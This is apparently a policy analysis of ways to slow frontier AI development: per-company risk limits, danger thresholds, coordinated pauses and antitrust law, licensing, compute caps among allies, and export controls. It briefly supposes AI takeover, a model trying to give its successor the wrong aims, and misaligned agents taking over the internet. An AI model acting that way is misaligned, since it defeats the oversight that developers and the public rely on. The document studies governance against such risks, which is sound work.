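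The AI Futures Project suggests an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each company. The figure rests on its guess that the rule could cut the chance of takeover during an 18-month takeoff from 75 to 40 percent. With three frontier companies, 18 months contain 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^54. Setting this equal to 60 percent gives

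p = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.9 percent.

The same calculation for the 75 percent risk at full speed gives 2.5 percent a month, so the rule would cut each company's monthly risk by nearly two-thirds. But the calculation assumes takeoff still takes 18 months, although the rule is supposed to slow it. If takeoff took 30 months, a risk of 1 percent per company-month would add up to about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of about 0.6 percent per company.

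Even the lower limit would be very permissive by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project still thinks companies might find the limit very hard to meet.

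A risk limit could affect how companies develop AI as well as how fast. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims, it could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, adding monitoring or switching to a safer but less efficient design. When the company had good evidence of safety, it could advance quickly. The delay would therefore come mainly late in takeoff, when progress is most dangerous, and its length would depend on how much safety work companies did.

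The rule's weak point is the assessors' judgment. METR's report on risks at frontier companies contains none of the numerical estimates the rule needs. Companies would press assessors to accept low figures, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Bribery would also be easier to conceal than under a compute rule, where an auditor can show that a company used too many chips for research. Gan also found that a fixed ceiling did worse than an open race when a foreign rival kept going.

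### Acting only after a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the employees' letter by proposing a conditional form of pacing. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses against threats like cyberattacks.

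IFP does not think automated research justifies such action yet. It found real evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but mixed evidence that this has sped up capability growth. For now, it recommends that CAISI draft the thresholds and plan how to move the resources while keeping the companies commercially viable. It also wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year so that officials can follow what is happening inside the companies.

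This version does not slow progress until a company crosses a threshold, and even then progress might remain much faster than it is today. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, as saying that most signers he knew had something similar in mind, a temporary slowdown to a pace still well above today's.

The conditional approach makes compromise easier, because people who think the thresholds are far away give up little by agreeing to them. IFP also argues that planning now could prevent a panicked response later, such as a broad ban on data centers. The approach's largest weakness is that by the time officials agree that a company has crossed a threshold, progress may be too fast for them to respond. Under IFP's plan, the government would then only consider moving resources, and that deliberation could use up more of the remaining time.

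### Pacing by agreement among companies

Companies could also slow down without a new law. On September 3, 2026, five legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked them to do so in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate and outsiders could verify. They did not propose how fast development should go or what should trigger a slowdown. They still wanted government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

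One earlier proposal, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), described in more detail how such an agreement might work. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training and deploying it and notify its competitors. They would pause work on similar models and restrict access to those they had already released. All the developers would stop publishing related research. Work would resume only after the first developer had investigated the problem and the models met a safety threshold.

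Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organize a pause among AI companies: public pressure, a contract among the companies, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange but gives nobody a reliable way to enforce a pause. Under a contract, a company could decide that breaking its promise was worth the penalty. They thought a shared auditor offered a good balance between safety and feasibility. Each company would authorize the auditor to test its models, warn the other companies and decide when work could resume. If companies chose different auditors, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

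Parts of this arrangement already exist. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Evaluators could help verify a slowdown, but giving them access doesn't commit a company to any particular pace.

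### The antitrust problem

An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, but for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes coordinated pausing as a hard case.

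The features that make a pause credible also make it look more like a cartel. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include the participation of several leading companies in several countries, proof that each has stopped, and rules for what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Lawfare warns that such a pause could look like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to sell their products.

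*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

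Good intentions may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. An antitrust expert cites the case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert answers on whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts opposed one, but many wanted the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain in advance what companies may do. Just Security reports that the law is now so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact competitors directly, even about security problems.

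AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests. Shared tests and warnings are probably easier to justify under current law than an agreed limit on progress.

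Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they did not analyze the law. Courts can still find an illegal agreement when competitors coordinate through an intermediary. A company can lawfully decide to slow down alone, but it risks losing customers to faster competitors. A government pacing rule avoids both difficulties because it applies to every company and doesn't require them to make a deal with each other.

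### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now. Some think it would clearly help, while others expect little or no net benefit. The argument for waiting is that an early slowdown mostly delays automated software engineering and adds less time to the more dangerous period afterward. It may also use up some of the lead over China before that lead is most valuable.

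Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now considers current models an excellent source of evidence, and fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. IFP would still limit action for now to preparation.

Waiting for the ideal moment is risky because the government might change its mind or recognize the milestone only after AI has passed it. An early rule would set a precedent and give auditors practice. Passing the law may also take years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that no existing statute clearly permits pacing rules, and estimated that a new one would take four to six years to pass and put into force. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even a quick law would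 need trained auditors and workable definitions, which take longer to develop.

These arguments support building the system early, even if its strictest limits come later. Everyone at the AI Futures Project favors trying a moderate version now, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. In Gan's model, moving another 5 percent of compute from capability research to published safety work would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by less than three weeks. That would use very little of the American lead and let companies and auditors work out the publication rules before the safety share has to rise.

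### How much time domestic pacing can buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing can buy "at most a year or so" unless China slows down too. That limit is its estimate of how long China would take to catch up, so if China needed only eight or nine months, a full pause would have to be that much shorter.

A slowdown uses up the American lead less quickly than a full stop. The minimum shares could delay the end of takeoff by about ten months while American companies kept advancing, and in Gan's race a similar rule kept the leader ahead. If China came too close, the United States could relax the rule and speed up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Domestic pacing might provide the first year, but the second would probably require China to slow down too.

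## Licensing and approval before training or release

An approval requirement stops each new model at a set stage until an official lets the developer continue, whereas a pacing rule slows everything the developer does. How much time an approval requirement buys depends mostly on which stage that is and what the developer may do while waiting.

### How an approval requirement works

An approval law needs a trigger to determine which models it covers. The simplest is an amount of training compute, which a developer knows before training starts. But as algorithms improve, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold soon become as capable as the ones lawmakers meant to cover. A trigger based on test scores avoids this problem, but it suits a license to release better than a license to train, because developers can't test a model before they train it.

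Testers then look for dangerous abilities and for signs that people could lose control of the model. Their results will often be open to dispute. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers disputed judgment calls unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still let the government refuse approval, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

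The review delays every model, including those that pass. If the regulator can refuse approval, the delay can be much longer, because a developer whose model fails has to fix it or give it up. Without that power, the developer can go ahead once the scheduled review ends, whatever the testers find.

### Release licenses and training licenses

A license to release matters only when a company wants to offer a model to customers. Until then, the company can train the model, use it for research and start building its successor. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Parekh. This does not by itself stop its researchers from using those models, and much of the danger during takeoff would come from such internal use. Refusing a license to train prevents the training run, so there is no new model to use,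 sell or steal.

Suppose a developer needs six months of work for each generation of models, and the law adds a 90-day review, or about three months. If the developer needs a license to release a model, it keeps working during the review. If it needs a license to train one, assume that all work on capabilities stops until regulators approve the next training run. The table shows the month in which each model is ready.

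| Generation | No rule | License to release: company has it | License to release: customers have it | License to train: company has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

If a license takes three months to get, requiring one before release means customers get every model three months late, but the delay never grows and the company's own research continues at full speed. If the license is required before training instead, each generation adds another three months, so the fourth arrives a year late.

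A release license can still slow research a little by delaying income. If sales double every year, a three-month delay leaves them about 16 percent lower at any date, so the developer may buy fewer chips.

A fixed wait before training slows a developer more when progress is fast. If each generation takes six months of work, a three-month wait would reduce the developer's speed to two-thirds. If AI researchers cut that work to two months, the same wait would reduce it to two-fifths. Developers could respond by making fewer, larger jumps between models. They would then wait less often, but each new model would differ more from the last one tested.

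In practice, stopping all work during a review would be hard. Researchers could still test ideas on small models, and new chips would keep arriving. If the company made half its normal progress during each wait, the fourth generation would be six months late instead of 12.

### American and European rules at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license to train or release a frontier model. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues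 Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to the legal commentary website Mondaq. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order also states that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Agencies therefore can't use the section to turn the review into a license, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel they have to take part anyway, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for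 AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order contained the beginnings of a workable system and should have made it mandatory. Even a mandatory version would delay release by a month at most and would not restrict training.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

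The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They face no penalty for missing that deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of these commitments requires a company to wait before training or releasing a model. The commitments could still make licensing easier to introduce later, because the auditors would already know the companies. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

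The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models offered in the EU, so developers can't avoid them by training abroad.

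Under the EU AI Act, developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. They must notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, and must then assess and reduce the most serious risks. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how much of a developer's internal work this covers. The Commission can therefore remove a dangerous product from the market, but it has much less control over the research that leads to the next one.

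### Amodei's proposals from June to November

Amodei first proposed a license for releasing models and later extended the idea to training them. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-approved private testers would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release.

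Amodei had favored transparency laws until then because he feared that early rules would target the wrong dangers. He wrote that a company given a fixed list of safety requirements could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter very little. That risk is a good reason to let an agency update its tests without waiting for a new law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that if a slowdown gained an "extra year or two" and developers used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. That figure is not a forecast of how much time the three steps would gain.

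The November plan goes further than the June one because it also covers work inside the companies. Developers near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release. Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule would require a wait of nine months.

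Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter than under a full stop. Lifland estimates that the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and are based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The wait alone would therefore provide much less time than Amodei's extra year, unless the agency extended it or blocked some training runs.

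Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) multiplied 14 days by six generations to get a total delay of 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Lifland's model, which allows for progress, gives a delay of about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four weeks for that of white-collar work. Häggström also argues that Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on its competitors.

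Amodei also postponed training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the calculation probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company may lose customers and gain time to improve security without AI progress slowing much.

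Congress has considered narrower powers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. In October, *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Such a limit would make it hard to block training, because officials could rarely show that an untrained model posed an imminent danger.

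### Review times for drugs and reactors

A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, according to Amodei. Most of that time goes to clinical trials. Once a company submits the results for a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide within about a year, or eight months for priority cases. The delay therefore depends much more on the evidence the agency requires than on its review time.

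How long licensing would delay AI depends on what developers would have to show. A law that required a fixed set of tests might delay each model by weeks, while one that required developers to prove a model safe could stop them for years, since nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model will behave well. Officials could turn a license into a pause just by raising the standard of evidence.

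Nuclear licensing shows how expensive approval can be for a new company. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the design in 2020 and formally certified it in 2023. NuScale said preparing the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work.

A $500 million cost would be 2.5 percent of the budget of an AI developer spending $20 billion a year, but half the budget of one spending $1 billion. A compute threshold would spare small developers at first, but they would face the full cost as they approached the frontier. With fewer new competitors, regulators would have fewer companies to inspect and competition might ease, but the existing companies would also gain power.

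### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants regulatory capture rests on this advantage for large companies. An established developer can afford the lawyers and testers, and may help write standards that its models already meet. Karpf, who wants regulation, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Critics of Anthropic's October draft complained that it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

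Amodei's plan addresses some of these concerns. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, and his June proposal asked for safeguards against political favoritism. The waiting period would also slow the leader most, because a follower could keep using its best model for research until it trained something significantly more capable. That would be an odd rule for Anthropic to choose if it only wanted to protect its position. The testing and audit requirements are easier to suspect of serving Anthropic's interests, since they would cost smaller rivals proportionally more as they caught up.

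Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. If the reports about the May phone calls are right, technology leaders helped delay an executive order that was then issued in a narrower form. The risk of capture in either direction depends heavily on who chooses and pays the testers. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. A licensing agency could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, so no auditor would lose a client by recommending a refusal.

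## Compute caps among allied states

A government's license requirement binds only the developers that need its permission. Several allied governments could set a common limit on compute and enforce it through the chip supply. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so these four countries could restrict most of the world's supply without China's consent.

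### Where the chips are and who makes them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

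Even fewer companies control production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the main steps:

| Step | Companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC, nearly all of them | Taiwan |
| Building the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
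| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

China is trying to reproduce each step, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1 percent if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

A government doesn't automatically control a company that has its headquarters or a factory in the country, as Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own firms hold one position. Each coalition member would need legal power over the company concerned and the will to use it.

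### A limit on each training run

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limiting the total compute that goes into any model to 10^27 operations and the speed of any AI system to 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second. Regulators could raise or lower the limits later.

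At first, developers would send regulators documented quarterly estimates of how much compute a model had used. Later, the chips would produce cryptographic proof of the amount. Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or they could stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed their license. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" but counts changes to hardware among the measures that are not ready to use.

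Developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs, so we can only estimate how today's largest runs compare with this cap. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or half the cap, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now near 5 × 10^27, five times the cap, though growth may have slowed recently.

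Developers have enough chips to exceed a cap of 10^27 operations. At typical efficiency, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 290,000 of them would reach the cap in 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, were equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips alone could reach the cap in about two weeks.

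If the largest runs were already near the cap, they would stop growing, but algorithms would keep improving, by about tenfold a year on Epoch AI's best guess. Effective compute would then grow 10-fold a year instead of 50-fold, and capability would advance at about 60 percent of its old speed. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is wide, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Developers could still use the rest of their chips for experiments, as long as each run stayed below the cap.

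To keep capability from rising, regulators would have to lower the cap about tenfold every year. After two years it would be 10^25 FLOP, which 2,900 H100s could reach in 100 days, and inspectors would be looking for ordinary server rooms instead of giant data centers. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving new models a broad set of tests and lowering the cap whenever a new model matches an older one's results with less compute. Regulators could use these tests to decide how far to lower the cap, but small violations would still be hard to find.

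### Limits on chips and on their production

A limit on the total number of chips each developer may use would slow experiments as well as the largest training runs. To enforce it, regulators would compare sales records with the chips they found in data centers. They would also need cloud companies to identify their customers, since a developer could rent extra chips or hide them in a subsidiary.

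Inspectors could not rely on visiting only the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* by Liang (2026) cites Epoch AI's count of just over 60 very large AI data centers, finished or under construction. Their combined capacity equals only about 27 percent of the AI compute now in use.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to solve this by gathering chips into monitored data centers, as Plan A would. No unmonitored site could have more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running for a year, 16 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, or one five-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The limit would allow small experiments but not secret frontier training. MIRI wants both the United States and China to join, but allies could apply the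 same rule among themselves.

A cap on chip production is easier to check, because regulators only have to watch a few factories and don't need to know what buyers do with the chips. It would take effect gradually. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and a stock built up at that rate grows equally fast. If production instead stayed at today's level, and no chips wore out, the stock after t years would be

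1 + t × ln 2.5

times its present size. The delay in the table is how much later the world would reach the same total:

| Years after production stops growing | Stock if growth had continued | Stock with constant production | Delay in total compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times today's | 1.9 times | 3 |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 2.8 times | 10 |
| 3 | 15.6 times | 3.7 times | 19 |

Frontier developers could at first outbid hospitals, universities and other buyers, leaving them with fewer chips. Higher prices would also encourage smuggling and investment in Chinese chip factories.

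### How a coalition could grow

Developers could escape any of these caps by moving to a country outside the coalition. As a remedy, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole countries that enforced them. National regulators would still inspect the companies, so a government would not have to show its developers' secrets to foreign officials. The standards could include a compute cap, though the proposal doesn't depend on one.

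Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. After some notice, a country would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost, but a government that stopped enforcing these bans would lose its own access to certified countries' markets. Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of countries if a wide agreement took too long.

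The import ban looks much harder to enforce than the chip ban. Customs officers can recognize a rack of AI servers, but they can't easily tell whether the engineers who designed a car used a model from an uncertified country. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue even in a certified country.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs in 2015 to deal with free-riding, in which a country benefits from others' emissions cuts without making its own. Club members adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In Nordhaus's model, voluntary agreements achieve very little, but a small tariff can sustain a large club if the carbon price is modest. At high carbon prices, many countries would rather pay the tariff than join. Similarly, a loose compute cap would probably attract more members to an AI coalition than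 a strict one.

Denying chips is a stronger penalty than a tariff because it both penalizes states for staying outside the coalition and makes the forbidden training harder. But an AI coalition is more vulnerable to a single holdout than a climate club is. Emissions cuts by a club's members help the climate even if other countries keep polluting, whereas one reckless AI project outside the coalition could endanger every member.

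### Free-riders, Washington and the Gulf

MIRI expects countries outside the coalition to cause trouble even if they never build a dangerous model. Members have to pay to monitor them, a heavy burden while the coalition is small. Companies in those countries can sell cheaper AI because they have no compliance costs, and companies inside the coalition then lobby their governments to leave. A few leading researchers could also move abroad and greatly strengthen a rival program. MIRI would forbid citizens of member countries from assisting banned research anywhere, and would offer countries that join access to the coalition's data centers for approved uses. These measures would help against free-riding, but a coalition that can't control the chips would have little computing power to offer or withhold.

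A coalition without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute and its leading chip designer. Trump rejects a slowdown, so for now no cap among allies could cover frontier AI development in the United States. His administration seems willing to make access to AI depend on loyalty. In August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese AI camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China's organization had 38 members by then. A later American government could require members of its bloc to accept a compute cap, but the present one is using the bloc to compete with China.

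Many countries would rather deal with both the United States and China. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from American and Chinese investment while in a "very precarious spot." A government in this position can ask each bloc for better terms, including a higher compute cap.

The Gulf monarchies have a stronger reason to stay out. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that they are offering developers energy and capital, and a cap elsewhere would make that offer more attractive. However, their data centers need American-designed chips, and China makes too few chips to replace them. If Washington enforced the cap, a Gulf state would do better to join and host data centers within the limits than to go without chips. The Gulf states would have no reason to join if Washington stayed out, because they could keep buying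 American chips. The coalition could also fail over how to divide the allowance, because every member that wants data centers will ask for a larger share.

### Middle powers acting without the superpowers

Some proposals therefore start with middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily meet the GDP threshold but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

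Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. If a country crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defense. The planners hope that the coalition would eventually grow so large that each superpower could isolate the other by joining.

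A cap on the middle powers' own developers would hardly slow frontier AI development. In 2025, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than a single cluster Amazon was building for Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Their power over chip production is much greater. If TSMC and the Korean memory makers stopped supplying American companies, the supply of new chips would soon fall sharply. If ASML alone stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep working, so the loss would mainly affect factories due to open years later. A complete halt in new chips could cause a long delay, such as the nine years that the AI Futures Model gives for a freeze at the start of 2027.

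The governments with this power would find it hard to use against Washington. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Washington could also offer favorable terms to the first members to leave the coalition. The planners want members to act together partly so that no country faces retaliation alone, but they admit that even total isolation may not stop a superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence.

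Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) more modestly proposes that middle powers work together to preserve some choice between American and Chinese technology. This looks achievable, but it wouldn't slow either superpower. Middle powers could have more effect by helping to enforce a cap that Washington had already accepted, through controls on memory, chipmaking machines and data centers that the US can't regulate alone.

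### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's plan, the "Manchester Compact", would include the superpowers from the start. Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker in September.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it. The announcement includes no compute cap, no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for countries that stay out.

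The Compact would therefore not slow AI directly. It could make a later cap quicker to introduce, because enforcing a cap also requires reporting and independent checks. Burnham has offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute. The organization that Trager and colleagues propose would similarly inspect companies for governments that lack the staff.

Common standards also can't make AI safe if nobody knows how. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

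The Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A requirement to report large training runs would be a useful start, even without a cap. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block anything stricter. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain's AI law is to follow the international agreement, so long negotiations could delay that law too.

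## Export controls and protection of model secrets

Unlike a compute cap, an export control slows a rival rather than the country that adopts it, which helps explain why export controls have much more support in Congress than a pause does. Keeping AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China delays the country most likely to build dangerous AI after the United States, and gives the United States more time to slow its own AI development before China catches up.

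That extra time slows the frontier only if American developers use it to slow down. If they keep racing, export controls may even speed up the frontier slightly, because the chips China can't buy go to other customers. About a tenth of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China. If the United States had received all of it instead, American compute would be about 14 percent larger. At a doubling time of six months, that would put American developers about a month ahead of where they are now.

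### How much longer the leader could pause

Gan tests three ways to slow the follower in the scenario where it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The risk figures rest on the same assumption as before, that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes takeoff.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses 12 months | Chance if it pauses as long as it can |
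|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

The middle two rows represent restrictions on chips. These restrictions reduce the risk by only about a point if the leader doesn't lengthen its pause. They also gain only a month and a half, which is small for the effort required. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would have to lose 44 percent of its research compute for its own research to slow by a quarter. Gan leaves out the cost and feasibility of all three changes.

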